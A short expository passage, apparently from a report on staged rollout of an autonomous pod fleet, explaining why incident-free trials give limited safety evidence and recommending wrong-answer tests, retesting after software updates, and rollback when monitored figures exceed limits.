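A trial without incidents is limited evidence that a fleet is safe. If four pods run for three months without an unsafe action, the rule of thumb puts their true combined rate below one a month. At the same rate per pod, 20 pods could have up to five a month, the same as in the calculation where the pods reject no wrong answers. Before moving to the next stage, the company therefore also needs good results from the wrong-answer tests, the hidden requests and the simulated storm, which produce failures often enough to count.

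Ma and colleagues rank the control of changes among the top priorities for training. A software update, for example, might improve how the pods read traffic signals but also change which answers they accept, so engineers should repeat the wrong-answer tests for each update before the fleet uses it. If a monitored figure gets worse than its limit, the company should return to the previous stage until it knows why.
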